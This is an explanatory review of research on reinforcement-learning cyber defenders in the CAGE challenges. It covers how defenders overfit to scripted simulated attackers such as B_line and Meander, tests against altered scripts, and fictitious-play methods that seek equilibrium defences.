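Kiely and colleagues don't name the teams, but the entry with the highest total, which was hierarchical, is probably the Cardiff agent, because its scores closely match those Hammar and colleagues report for that agent. Kiely and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical approach was the most capable, and four of the top five entries support this. The approach alone doesn't explain the result, however, because the worst hierarchical entry lost more than three times as much to Meander as the best one did. The best ensemble also scored better against B_line than the Cardiff agent did.

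The best single-agent entry scored about the same against both scripts, and worse against each than the Cardiff agent. This fits the trade-off described by Kiely and colleagues, in which a policy trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while a policy trained against all of them does less well against each than a specialist would. The entries also differed in network design and tuning, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

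Agents with good scores used quite different strategies. The Cardiff agent relied mainly on analysing machines and removing the intruder before it gained root access, while the best ensemble and another hierarchical entry relied on decoys. The Cardiff agent used proportionally more decoys in short episodes and more detection and removal in long ones.

The same defender could also act differently against different scripts. Against B_line, the best ensemble mostly used one type of decoy, called Femitter. Against Meander, it spread many types of decoy across the network and restored machines more often. Kiely and colleagues think this suits the scripts, because a narrow defence is enough against an attacker that repeats one plan. The ensemble has no selector, so training against known attackers can produce a script-specific defence that nobody designed. The evidence is the percentage of each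 type of action, which doesn't show what the defender was reacting to.

### Why recognising the script pays

Foley and colleagues state that they built their hierarchical defender specifically to exploit the presence of two known attackers. They tested each specialist against both scripts for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Specialist | Against B_line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B_line | −12.95 | −269.64 |
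| Trained against Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |

The specialist trained against Meander also defends fairly well against B_line. Foley and colleagues suggest that Meander's wider exploration forces a defender to learn a broader defence, while a defender trained against B_line is prone to overfit to its predictable route. Training against a more varied script may therefore reduce overfitting, but this comparison includes only one specialist of each kind.

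If the attacker is equally likely to be either script, a defender that always picks the right specialist averages −15.3. One that always uses the Meander specialist averages −21.3, so accurate recognition adds 6 points per episode. Using the wrong specialist for a whole episode lowers the score by 252 points if the attacker is Meander, but by only 12 if it is B_line. A defender that must choose once per episode should pick the B_line specialist only when it is more than about 95% sure that the attacker is B_line.

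In its first four moves, B_line scans a single host and attacks it, while Meander scans several hosts before it attacks. The defender always sees these scans, so Foley and colleagues used a simple rule to identify the attacker. If two different hosts have been scanned within four steps, the attacker is Meander. Otherwise, it is B_line or there is no attacker. The rule was correct in all 1,000 test episodes.

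Recognizing the attacker more accurately improved the full defender only modestly. The older selector, from the design that won the first challenge, was much less accurate, but it chose a specialist again at every step and so could correct its mistakes. When Foley and colleagues replaced it with their rule and kept the same two specialists, the average score improved from −21.2 to −17.3 against Meander and hardly changed against B_line. Much of their overall gain came from better specialists.

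Bayes' rule shows what this kind of recognition leaves out. Let h be what the defender has observed so far. If both scripts are equally likely at the start, the probability that the attacker is B_line is

P(B_line | h) = P(h | B_line) / [P(h | B_line) + P(h | Meander)]

Once h includes scans of two hosts within four steps, P(h | B_line) is 0, so the attacker must be Meander, and the defender's best policy from then on is the best response to Meander. Any attacker other than these two scripts has a prior probability of 0, which no observation can raise. Training therefore gives the defender no reason to keep a general-purpose policy, and a selector built this way has to treat every new attacker as one of those it was trained on.

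The network, like the attackers, was predictable. When Hammar and colleagues randomised the layout of the user and enterprise subnets at the start of each episode, the Cardiff agent's score against B_line fell from about −14 to −429. Their search-based defender, which had access to a simulator of the network, still scored about −13.

### The finite-state attacker of CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, TTCP replaced the fixed network with randomised security zones, each with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines. Five blue agents share the defence, and each zone can have one red agent. The defenders lose points mainly when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when an attacker disrupts a service. Actions now take different amounts of time. For example, an exploit takes four steps and restoring a machine takes five.

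The standard attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent, records its progress on each host it knows about. The four stages are known (K), services scanned (S), user access (U) and root access (R). Each stage has a second version, marked with an added D, for hosts whose subnet the attacker has already scanned for other machines. A ninth state marks hosts where the agent has nothing left to do.

When an action finishes, the agent updates the record. A successful exploit moves a host from S to U, for example, while a failed one leaves it at S. The agent also checks whether the defender has removed it from any host. It then picks a known host at random and chooses an action with the probabilities below, taken from CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview*. Service scans can be fast or quiet.

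| State | Scan subnet | Fast service scan | Quiet service scan | Check for decoys | Exploit | Escalate | Impact | Degrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | – | – | – |
| KD | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| S | 0.25 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| SD | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| U | 0.50 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| UD | – | – | – | – | – | 1.00 | – | – |
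| R | 0.50 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RD | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Impact stops an important service, and Degrade makes users' work on the targeted host fail more often. The agent can also withdraw from a host, but the default probability is 0.

If a host is in state KD and every action succeeds, FiniteStateRedAgent needs an average of about 3.3 actions to take it: one service scan, 1⅓ actions to get past the exploit stage (a quarter of its choices there are decoy checks), and one escalation. Because it picks hosts at random, it will need about 33 choices to take a particular host if it knows ten, whereas B_line would need three actions in a row. FiniteStateRedAgent is therefore much less predictable and much less purposeful than B_line.

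The agent also doesn't adapt its random choices to the defender's methods. A fast service scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a quiet one takes three steps and has a 25% chance. The agent chooses between them with equal probability, even if the defender has just caught it several times after fast scans.

The documentation explains how to create variants by editing the probabilities or by making the agent favour servers or hosts in particular states. The official evaluation uses only the stock version, for 100 episodes of 500 steps. A CAGE 4 defender therefore does not need to identify its attacker, but it can still specialise in this single set of probabilities. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) later altered these probabilities to build a harsher opponent in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*.

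## Defenders meet unfamiliar scripts, 2022 to 2025

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) froze six defenders and ran them against a different script to test whether they depended on their training scripts. Their team at Apple had entered all six in CAGE 2, including the ensemble that came second. Each had trained against both B_line and Meander.

### One rule changed in Meander

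Meander keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and does not exploit them again unless its latest exploit failed. This rule stops it from wasting moves on hosts it already controls, but it also means that Meander never retakes a host from which the defender has removed it. Wolk and colleagues deleted the rule to create RandomMeander, which exploits known hosts at random, including those it has already taken.

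They ran every defender against both versions for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They also ran three simple untrained defenders, which show how dangerous each attacker is to a defender that cannot have overfitted.

| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 | −18% |
| Acts at random | −566.4 | −428.2 | −24% |
| Only restores machines | −192.6 | −175.2 | −9% |
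| Ensemble of five ensembles | −19.5 | −26.8 | +38% |
| Ensemble of seven policies | −19.8 | −26.3 | +33% |
| One policy, trained on each script in turn | −18.2 | −24.7 | +35% |
| One policy, trained mostly on one script at a time | −24.3 | −27.0 | +11% |
| One policy, trained on an even mix | −22.8 | −37.5 | +65% |
| Two-level policy (picks an action, then a target) | −57.9 | −42.1 | −27% |

RandomMeander is a weaker attacker than Meander, since all three untrained defenders lost less to it. But five of the six trained defenders lost more to RandomMeander than to Meander. The exception, the two-level policy, was by far the worst against Meander. Wolk and colleagues suggest that this policy was less closely tuned to the details of each script.

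The falls were modest in absolute terms, at 3 to 15 points, and every trained defender still did far better than the one that only restores machines. But part of the best defenders' lead was specific to Meander. The top four scored between −18.2 and −22.8 against Meander, and one of them dropped to second to last against the milder RandomMeander, behind a defender that had scored lower than it against Meander.

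The scripts' ranking by damage also reverses when the defender is trained. On a network with no defence, B_line, the most predictable script, does the most damage (−1,134), followed by Meander (−972) and RandomMeander (−794). Against the ensemble of ensembles, the losses are 11.5 for B_line, 19.5 for Meander and 26.8 for RandomMeander. Wolk and colleagues found that scores varied a good deal with the simulator's random seed, so small gaps between defenders mean little.

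### Swapping B_line and Meander

A simpler test is to train a defender against one of the two CAGE scripts and evaluate it against the other. Foley and Highnam (2024) did this in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* with the two specialists inside the agent that won the first CAGE Challenge. Foley and colleagues repeated the test in CAGE 2 with the same design.

| Challenge | Trained against | Tested against B_line | Tested against Meander |
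|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 | B_line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| CAGE 1 | Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| CAGE 2 | B_line | −16.80 | −201.13 |
| CAGE 2 | Meander | −123.91 | −30.39 |

Comparing two specialists against the same attacker controls for one script being harder than the other. In every column, the specialist trained on the other script lost at least three and a half times as much as the one trained on that attacker.

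The penalty for facing an unfamiliar opponent depends on the defender's design as well as the opponent. In CAGE 2, an older defender trained against Meander scored −123.91 against B_line, while a newer one with a deeper neural network scored −24.91. Training against Meander, which explores widely, therefore doesn't guarantee a good defence against other opponents.

Foley and colleagues' best B_line specialist lost about 270 points to Meander. A second specialist, which differed only in how it encoded its observations, lost about 145 to Meander but did slightly worse against B_line (−14.43, compared with −12.95). A developer who chose between them by their scores against B_line, their training opponent, would have picked the one that lost more to Meander.

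Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) got a very different result in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*. Their defender, GACD, represents the network as a graph of connected machines, and they designed it to work on networks of different shapes. They trained one copy against Meander only and another against B_line only, then swapped the opponents. The copy trained on Meander scored −15.93 ± 5.24 against B_line, and the copy trained on B_line scored −20.76 ± 14.52 against Meander.

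The paper gives no score for either copy against its own training opponent, so nobody can calculate how far performance fell. The nearest yardstick is the paper's test of the Cardiff specialists, each trained and evaluated on the same script:

| Attacker in the test | GACD trained on the other script | Cardiff specialist for this script | GACD variant trained on both scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | −15.93 | −13.23 | −41.78 |
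| Meander | −20.76 | −16.28 | −20.49 |

Against an unfamiliar script, GACD scored only about 3 to 4 points below the Cardiff specialists. This comparison is rough. In the last column, a GACD variant trained on B_line did much worse against that script than the copy that had never met it. The two differ in how they learn to represent the network, and perhaps in the networks they trained on, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the opponent. They do suggest that the collapse seen in Foley and colleagues' B_line specialists is avoidable.

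### An attacker that only slows down

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed the attackers without changing their strategies. On each turn, Sleepy-B_line and Sleepy-Meander have a 50% chance of doing nothing. Otherwise they make the move the original script would have made. King and colleagues compare this to a defender that trained against automated attackers and then meets a slower, human one.

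They tested the Cardiff agent, with its selector and specialists, and their own graph-based defender, a single policy trained with PPO on episodes in which B_line and Meander were equally likely. Both defenders were frozen. Their scores were almost the same on the standard test, where the graph-based defender scored −14.09 against B_line and −16.94 against Meander over 100 steps.

Against the slower attackers, the Cardiff agent's score worsened by as much as 1,982%. The graph-based defender's score improved by 50% against Sleepy-B_line and stayed about the same or improved slightly against Sleepy-Meander. King and colleagues explain that the Cardiff agent misclassified Sleepy-Meander as B_line and selected the wrong specialist. A 1,982% decline from the Cardiff agent's 100-step score of −16.60 against Meander would give about −346, which is the same order of magnitude as the loss Foley and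 colleagues measured when a B_line specialist faced Meander at full speed.

The four-step rule that Foley and colleagues used to recognise the attacker shows how a pause can cause this mistake. To trigger the rule, Meander needs three moves, one to scan the subnet and two to scan hosts. If it skips each turn with probability ½, the chance that it makes at least three moves in four steps is

4 · (½)⁴ + (½)⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31%

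The rule would select the B_line specialist in the other 69% of episodes. The Cardiff agent's selector may differ in detail, but any selector that relies on the first few moves has this weakness.

King and colleagues did not run Cardiff's Meander specialist alone against Sleepy-Meander, so their experiment doesn't show whether the selector caused the whole loss or the specialist also depended on the attacker's pace.

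In a second experiment, they trained graph-based defenders against one script and tested them against both scripts. Against the unfamiliar script, these defenders did about as well as Wolk and colleagues' two-level policy, the weakest of the six Apple entries. This result is less encouraging than GACD's, although both methods use graphs.

The defender trained only on Meander also did slightly worse against Meander than the defender trained on both scripts. Kiely and colleagues had described the opposite, with a specialist beating a generalist at the specialist's own task. A true best response to Meander would have scored at least as well as the generalist, so the specialist must not have learned one. King and colleagues think it had settled on a policy that small changes could not improve. Training against B_line may have helped the generalist avoid this, because B_line heads straight for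 the operational server, which gives a defender more practice at protecting it.

Foley and Highnam had found a similar result in CAGE 1. Their full agent, which could switch between its two specialists at every step, scored −5.84 against Meander, while the Meander specialist alone scored −7.06. Both advantages are small, and another training run might reverse them.

### How a defender overfits to its opponent

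Policy-gradient methods such as PPO improve a policy by following an estimate of

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)]

Here J is the expected return, π(a | s) is the probability that the defender takes action a in state s, and A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in that state. E is the average over the states and actions that occur in play against the training opponent. A state that never occurs in training contributes nothing to this average. If it occurs later, against a new attacker, the neural network still outputs an action, but with weights that training adjusted for other situations.

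As the defender improves, its experience can narrow further. Once it reliably stops B_line at the enterprise servers, it seldom gets to practise removing an intruder from the operational server. An attacker that gets past the enterprise servers by another method would then meet a defender with little experience of what to do next.

Meander's rule against exploiting the same host twice creates a gap of this kind. Once a defender playing against Meander has cleaned a host, that host stays safe, so the defender loses nothing by neglecting it. RandomMeander tries to retake hosts it has lost. Wolk and colleagues think these attempts, which their defenders had not seen Meander make, explain part of its success.

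Some results with curiosity fit this account. Curiosity is a training bonus for reaching states whose outcome the agent cannot yet predict. Foley and Highnam report that it improved their B_line specialist's score by a factor of nearly two, even against B_line itself. In CAGE 2, Foley and colleagues found that it did not help their Meander specialist, and they attribute this to Meander's wide exploration.

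A defender can also come to rely on the order in which an attacker picks its targets. In the standard CAGE 2 network, each of four user machines leads B_line to only one of two enterprise servers. Wolk and colleagues connected all four machines to both servers, which gave B_line a choice of routes without changing its rules. The ensemble of ensembles then lost 19.4 points to B_line over 100 steps, up from 11.5. The ensemble's score against Meander barely changed, because Meander takes all the user machines before moving on to the servers. The two-level policy and the policy trained on an even mix were unaffected.

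Knowing an attacker's route can help a defender more than accurate information about which machines the attacker holds. Wolk and colleagues trained a defender that always knew which attacker it faced and which machines that attacker held. It scored −14.9 against B_line, worse than the −11.5 of the ensemble of ensembles, which relied on noisy alerts. They attribute this to B_line's fixed path, which makes its next move easy to anticipate. However, the fully informed defender used mostly default training settings, so weaker tuning may account for some of the gap.

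A defender that has to tell its opponents apart can use timing as a cue. If a selector identifies every attacker correctly in training by counting early scans, training gives it no signal to learn other cues, such as whether the attacker spreads across a subnet later in the episode.

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, met the same problem outside CAGE. It reported in 2024 that its early defenders had overfitted to hard-coded adversaries. Its projects had typically used no more than five networks or adversaries. ARCD published no scores showing how large the effect was. Its developers also had to rework the adversaries' scripts whenever they changed the network.

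ARCD responded with Project Odin, which aimed to train a red agent by reinforcement learning as an opponent for training defenders. Security staff from a national telecoms provider helped devise attack strategies, and the researchers based rewards on qualities such as stealth, effort and persistence. The first version always attacked the same machine, so they switched to random targets to make it more general. It then got stuck repeating one action until they made its learning rate fall gradually during training. On a ten-machine network, the trained agent made fewer invalid moves and reached its target in fewer steps. Training defenders against it was still only planned in August 2024, so the researchers had not yet shown that a learned attacker would fix the overfitting.

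### What transfers to a new attacker

Mixed training helps when the test attacker resembles something in the mixture, but it doesn't expose defenders to behavior that the mixture leaves out. King and colleagues' generalist coped with both scripts and with their slower versions. All six Apple defenders had also trained on both scripts, yet five performed worse when one rule was removed from Meander.

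A better representation of the network can help a defender generalise from limited experience. Most CAGE 2 defenders receive a fixed list of numbers, with each position assigned to a particular machine, so what they learn about one user machine does not automatically apply to another. A graph neural network processes every machine with the same weights and combines its data with that of its neighbours, so a response learned on one server can carry over to a similar machine that the attacker never touched during training. This may be why GACD did so well after training on B_line alone, but Ramamurthy and Dhir did not run the same test with a list-based version of their defender.

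King and colleagues credit the graph representation for their defender's tolerance of slow attackers. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation, because the Cardiff agent also relies on a selector and their defender does not. A list-based policy trained on both scripts, with no selector to mislead, might have handled Sleepy-Meander just as well. Running Wolk and colleagues' ensembles against the slower attackers would have tested this.

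A defender that tolerates a new attacker may still fail when the network changes. The defender that King and colleagues tested against the slow attackers processes the network as a graph but then joins the results into a list with a fixed order. When they shuffled the order of all the machines, its score fell to −1,950.72, little better than the −1,999.41 that random actions score. The scores of two other versions, which keep the machines separate until the final choice of action, changed by less than 2%. King and colleagues describe no test of those two versions against the slow attackers.

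### Why another script is a limited test

A defender's worst-case loss is at least as large as its loss to any one attacker, so a defender that does well against another script could still lose much more to a different attacker. In the two-server game, the defender that always guards A would also do well against the randomised script, although its worst case is no better.

The scripts in these experiments are also similar to one another. RandomMeander and the two sleepy attackers keep the original starting point, goal and set of actions, and B_line and Meander differ mainly in the information they have and the order in which they move. None of them looks for the defender's weak points. Wolk and colleagues acknowledge that, although they measured only a small drop, an untested strategy might do far more damage.

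To interpret a fall in score, a researcher needs the defender's result against its training opponent and some measure of the new attacker's strength. Wolk and colleagues provide both. King and colleagues' attackers are plainly weaker than the originals, which is enough to judge their strength, but the GACD test lacks the defender's result against its training opponent. Percentages can also mislead when good scores are close to zero. The ensemble of ensembles lost 38% more to RandomMeander, an increase of about 7 points in an episode where an undefended network loses 794.

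Hicks and colleagues advise developers to define the range of attackers they expect before building a training environment. Test scripts drawn from that range would show how a defender performs on average against plausible opponents, but would find its worst case only by chance. A person can write a script that does great harm, as Rice and colleagues later did in CAGE 4, where a defender called KEEP fell from −187 against the stock attacker to −1,116 against theirs. Developers can instead train an attacker to find the weakness, as Masukawa and colleagues did when they worsened the returns of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%.

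## Fictitious play and equilibrium defenders, 2021 to 2023

In fictitious play, each new defender trains against a mixture of all the attackers found so far, and a new attacker then looks for the defenders' remaining weaknesses. Two projects published in 2023 applied this method to network defence, both aiming for a Nash equilibrium.

### How fictitious play works

The method dates from 1951. In the version that stores every policy, it runs as follows:

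1. Start with one policy for each side, often a random one.
2. Train a new defender against the pool of attackers, drawing one from the pool for each episode. The result approximates the best response to the pool.
3. Add this defender to the defender pool.
4. Train a new attacker against the defender pool in the same way, and add it to the attacker pool.
5. Estimate exploitability by training fresh opponents against both pools. If either side could still gain much by switching, return to step 2.

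The two-server game, where server A is worth 10 and server B is worth 6, is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the attacker pool starts with the script that always attacks A.

| Round | Attackers in the pool (striking A, striking B) | New defender | Share of defenders guarding A | Worst-case loss of the defender pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | Guards A | 1.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | Guards A | 1.00 | 6 |
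| 3 | 1, 2 | Guards B | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Guards B | 0.50 | 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | Guards A | 0.60 | 4 |
| 6 | 3, 3 | Guards A | 0.67 | 4 |

In round 3, for example, two of the three attackers strike B. The new defender would lose 4 on average by guarding A but only 3.33 by guarding B, so it guards B.

In naive self-play, each side trains only against its latest opponent, so a single switch by the attacker reverses the defender's best response. In fictitious play, the nth policy makes up only 1/n of the pool, so the mixture changes in smaller and smaller steps. Old opponents stay in the pool, so a defender that stops guarding server A still loses reward to the old attackers that target it. The new policies keep switching between A and B, but the share guarding A approaches its equilibrium value of 0.625, and the worst case approaches its equilibrium value of 3.75. Game theorists have proved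 that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game if each best response is exact.

The guarantee applies only to the mixture. Each defender in this pool always guards one particular server, so its own worst case is 6 or 10. To get the guarantee, a defender has to draw a policy from the pool at random for each episode or train one network to imitate the average. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), introduced in 2016, uses the second method. Each player has one network that learns the best response by reinforcement learning and another that learns to copy the player's average behaviour.

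Averaging also slows learning. McDonald notes that the tenth policy in a pool supplies 10% of the next opponent's training games, while the fiftieth supplies 2%, so strategies discovered late have little influence. Some projects therefore favour recent opponents. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against the latest policy and the rest against older ones.

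### Intrusion response as a question of timing

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, observed that most earlier work had trained defenders against static attackers, and that little was known about how those defenders would perform against adaptive ones. Their own earlier self-play had produced unstable results in one scenario. In the 2023 paper, they simplified the decisions enough to prove what a good strategy looks like.

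In their game, the attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to end it. The defender has seven actions, which it must take in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, the next four drop traffic that triggers increasingly serious alerts, and the last cuts off all outside access. At each step, the defender decides only whether to take the next action or wait, which makes its task an optimal stopping problem.

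If the defender has l actions left, the rewards at each step are:

- −2/l if it acts when there is no intrusion
- 20/l if it acts during an intrusion
- −1 if it waits during an intrusion
- 0 if it waits when there is no intrusion, or if the attacker ends the intrusion

The attacker receives the opposite amount, so the game is zero-sum. The penalty for a false alarm is about 0.29 at the first action and 2 at the last. Each action raises the chance that the defence stops an ongoing intrusion, and the last action ends the game.

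The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts from an intrusion-detection system, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. The update depends on how common each alert count is with and without an intrusion. It also depends on how likely the attacker is to start or stop, so the defender needs a model of the attacker's strategy. The attacker sees everything, including the alerts and the defender's past actions.

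Hammar and Stadler proved that, against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response that consists of seven thresholds. With l actions left, it acts when b reaches the threshold α_l, and

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇

The defender therefore needs less evidence to take its first, less disruptive action than to shut down the gateway. The proof requires that higher alert counts be stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was almost always true in the measured data.

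The attacker's best response also has thresholds if the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises and always acts when it is certain. The attacker delays starting an intrusion, or ends one under way, when the defender is likely to act. This strategy needs 14 thresholds, one for starting and one for ending an intrusion at each number of remaining defensive actions.

### Learning the thresholds

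Because of these proofs, Hammar and Stadler's learning algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP), has to find only 7 thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker, instead of thousands of neural network weights. To find a best response, T-FP nudges all the thresholds at once in random directions, simulates one game with the nudge and one with its opposite, and moves the thresholds towards the better result. It repeats this 50 times, then stores the new thresholds. Each player's strategy is a mixture of all the thresholds stored for that player.

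T-FP measures exploitability as the sum of what the two sides could gain by switching to a best response. It stops when an estimate of this sum falls below 0.2.

To make the simulation realistic, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 devices, simulated customers and a real intrusion-detection system, Snort. They recorded alerts on this copy over 23,000 time steps of 30 seconds each and used them to estimate how alert counts differ with and without an intrusion. They then trained the strategies in the simulator and tested them on the working copy, where the attacker ran real scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits.

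Each training run took about five hours. In four runs, exploitability fell to a low level and the strategies settled within about 100 rounds. The strategies were clearly randomized, as the theory predicts for a defender that is unsure whether an intrusion has begun. The attacker's position was strongest when the defender estimated the chance of an intrusion at about 25%. When its estimate was higher, the defender was likely to use up its actions before the attacker struck.

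Hammar and Stadler compared the T-FP defender with two fixed rules, one that acted on any alert and one that acted once Snort had dropped 100 packets. Both rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the T-FP defender improved. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps against the T-FP defender and three against the Snort rule. The rule that acted on any alert kept intrusions close to zero steps, but only because it tended to use all seven actions before an intrusion began, which also cut off the customers. The T-FP defender blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule and much more attack traffic. It performed almost as well on the working copy as in the simulator.

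The comparison shows that fixed defensive rules perform poorly against an attacker that adapts. However, neither rule was trained against a scripted attacker, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance a defender loses by training against one.

T-FP also reduced exploitability much faster than NFSP, which does not use the thresholds. The other baseline, Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI), computes the value of the game by dynamic programming, working backwards from later positions to earlier ones. HSVI's own error measure fell below 5 within an hour. Hammar and Stadler judged that it converged about as well as T-FP, though the two methods' measures aren't directly comparable.

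Without such a shortcut, looking for an equilibrium can take a long time. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, timed several methods on a related game. PPO took about 9 minutes to learn a best response to a static attacker. NFSP took about 919 minutes to come close to an equilibrium, and ordinary fictitious play took about 4,800. Naive best-response training kept oscillating.

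The T-FP attacker adapts only its timing. Once an intrusion begins, it picks commands at random from a fixed list, much like a script. The defender's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that chooses quieter exploits, because the alert counts would no longer follow the measured pattern.

### Fictitious play in a small CybORG network

McDonald's thesis let both sides choose their actions as well as their timing. It used a modified version of CybORG that accepted moves from a learning attacker and a learning defender at the same time. McDonald, Li and Al Mallah later published this line of work in a journal as *Finding the Optimal Security Policies for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2024).

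The network was a reduced version of the CAGE network, with three user machines, one operational host and the operational server. As in CAGE 2, the attacker had a permanent foothold on a further user machine. The attacker had 19 possible actions and the defender had 16. Each game lasted 12 steps.

The scoring resembled CAGE 2's but was zero-sum, so the attacker gained every point the defender lost. At each step, the attacker gained 10 points for disrupting the operational server, 1 for root access to each operational machine, 0.1 for root access to each additional user machine, and 1 if the defender restored a machine. Lower scores are better for the defender.

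McDonald trained 100 generations of policies with PPO. Each generation produced one defender and one attacker and took about 30 minutes on a single computer, so the full run took roughly 50 hours. Training used batches of 5,120 games and stopped after three batches without improvement. A new defender needed at least 113,000 games.

The procedure differed from textbook fictitious play. Each new defender trained against all past attackers with equal probability, but each new attacker played 90% of its games against the latest defender and 10% against older ones. This made the attacker concentrate on the newest defender's mistakes. McDonald then repeated the process with the roles reversed to find a strong attacker. The standard convergence proof doesn't cover this variant, so the evidence for it is empirical.

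The first generation shows that training against a weak opponent can leave a defender badly unprepared for a stronger one. The first defender trained only against an attacker that moved at random, and it conceded an average of 0.02 points. It had learned to avoid restoring machines, because doing so carried a one-point penalty and the random attacker almost never broke in. The first trained attacker then scored 56.20 against this defender, close to the maximum. The attacker cannot disrupt the server before step 8, so it must have done so on almost every step from then on.

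This collapse is larger than any in the tests that swapped one script for another. But the random attacker barely attacked, so the result is weak evidence about a defender trained against a competent script such as B_line.

### A cycle over one server

Scores improved sharply over the first few generations and then more slowly. McDonald traced much of the later improvement to a few decisions where a predictable choice loses. The clearest example is when the attacker has just gained user access to the operational server. The attacker can escalate to root access or exploit the server again, while the defender can restore the server or wait. Both choose at the same time, but the simulator carries out the defender's action first.

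| | Defender restores | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker escalates | Attacker gets 1 point but loses the server | Attacker gets 1 point, and another when the defender has to restore on the next step |
| Attacker exploits again | Attacker gets 1 point and keeps its access | Attacker gets nothing and keeps its access |

Early attackers always escalated, so defenders learned to restore the server immediately. Attackers then exploited it again on every step, so defenders were penalized for one restoration after another. Defenders do better against this attack by waiting, but waiting makes escalation worthwhile again.

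Later policies chose at random between the options at this point. A similar choice arose on the user machines. The attacker needed root access to one of them to find the operational machines. Elsewhere, each side usually had one clearly best action.

### How exploitable the final policies were

McDonald played every defender against every attacker for 50 games each and took each policy's worst average against any single opponent as its worst case. The best defender, from generation 82, conceded an average of at most 5.39 points against any attacker, and the best attacker, from generation 72, scored an average of at least 3.97 against any defender.

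The defenders became much less exploitable over time. The attackers improved less, and their worst cases were all within two points of each other. Even early attackers did well by heading straight for the server and re-exploiting any machine the defender restored, so a direct attack like B_line's is hard to improve on in this small game.

As a further test, McDonald froze the two best policies and trained new opponents against each of them, with four attempts per side. The best new attacker scored 5.36 against the frozen defender, and the best new defender held the frozen attacker to 3.97. Both results nearly matched the worst cases already found in the pools. However, the new opponents were trained with the same algorithm and settings as the original policies, so both tests could have missed a weakness that PPO tends not to find.

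McDonald treats 5.36 and 3.97 as close to the best guarantees for each side. At an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the two numbers would be equal. The gap of about 1.4 points means the policies are only approximately in equilibrium, even though McDonald assigns the best policy in each pool an exploitability of 0. Some of the gap may be unavoidable for single policies that act only on the current observation, because the equality assumes that players can remember the past or draw a whole policy at random before each game. The gap is still small compared with the 56.20 points that the first defender conceded.

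Finally, McDonald played the frozen policies, the dedicated opponents and two random agents against one another for 1,000 games per pairing. The table gives the attacker's average score. "Equilibrium" marks the two best policies from fictitious play.

| Defender | Equilibrium attacker | Dedicated attacker | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4.79 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Dedicated | 4.02 | 4.98 | 0.03 |
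| Random | 15.43 | 12.24 | 4.06 |

The dedicated attacker scored 0.59 points more than the equilibrium attacker against the defender it had trained on, but 3.19 points less against the random defender. It had specialized, and its actions were predictable in almost every situation.

The dedicated defender, by contrast, did at least as well as the equilibrium defender against all three attackers. It probably has weaknesses too, since it was also trained against a single opponent, but McDonald didn't train an attacker to find them. The thesis shows that fictitious play can produce a defender that is hard to exploit in a small game, but it doesn't compare that defender with one trained against a competent script such as B_line or Meander.

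The strategies also depend on details of the simulator. Exploiting a machine that the attacker already controls makes sense only because the defender's action takes effect first within each step. Both agents have access to the number of steps remaining, so a defender can ignore an intrusion on the last step if it no longer affects the score. Removing an intruder without restoring the machine seldom worked except on the operational host, possibly because of a bug, and the trained defender's strategy accounted for this too. McDonald suggests using such behaviour to improve simulators, since it shows which unrealistic rule matters most to an optimised agent's strategy.

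Larger networks would be harder to solve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2023), a survey, notes that near-optimal policies are difficult to find even in simple adversarial games, and lists scaling up the methods that limit exploitability as future work. The policies in the thesis also work only on the network they were trained on.

### The objection that network defence is not one game

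An equilibrium protects a defender against every strategy the game allows, but a real attacker can do things the game leaves out. In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) argue that network defence is "a collection of games with uncertain and possibly drifting rules". Attack techniques, the network, the services users need and the actions open to the defender all change.

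Suppose the network in the two-server game also has a third server, C, worth 8, which the model omits. The equilibrium defender divides its time between A and B and never guards C, so an attacker that finds C takes 8 points every time. The defender's guarantee of losing no more than 3.75 no longer holds, and it loses as much to this attacker as the specialist that always guards A.

Molina-Markham and colleagues propose training and testing defenders on a distribution of environments. Researchers would write programs that make random choices about the network, its users and the attacker, so each run would produce a different environment. The range of environments has to be limited, because nobody could learn or evaluate a defence against arbitrary behaviour. This approach shaped FARLAND, a training framework built by MITRE, a US research organisation, and the National Security Agency.

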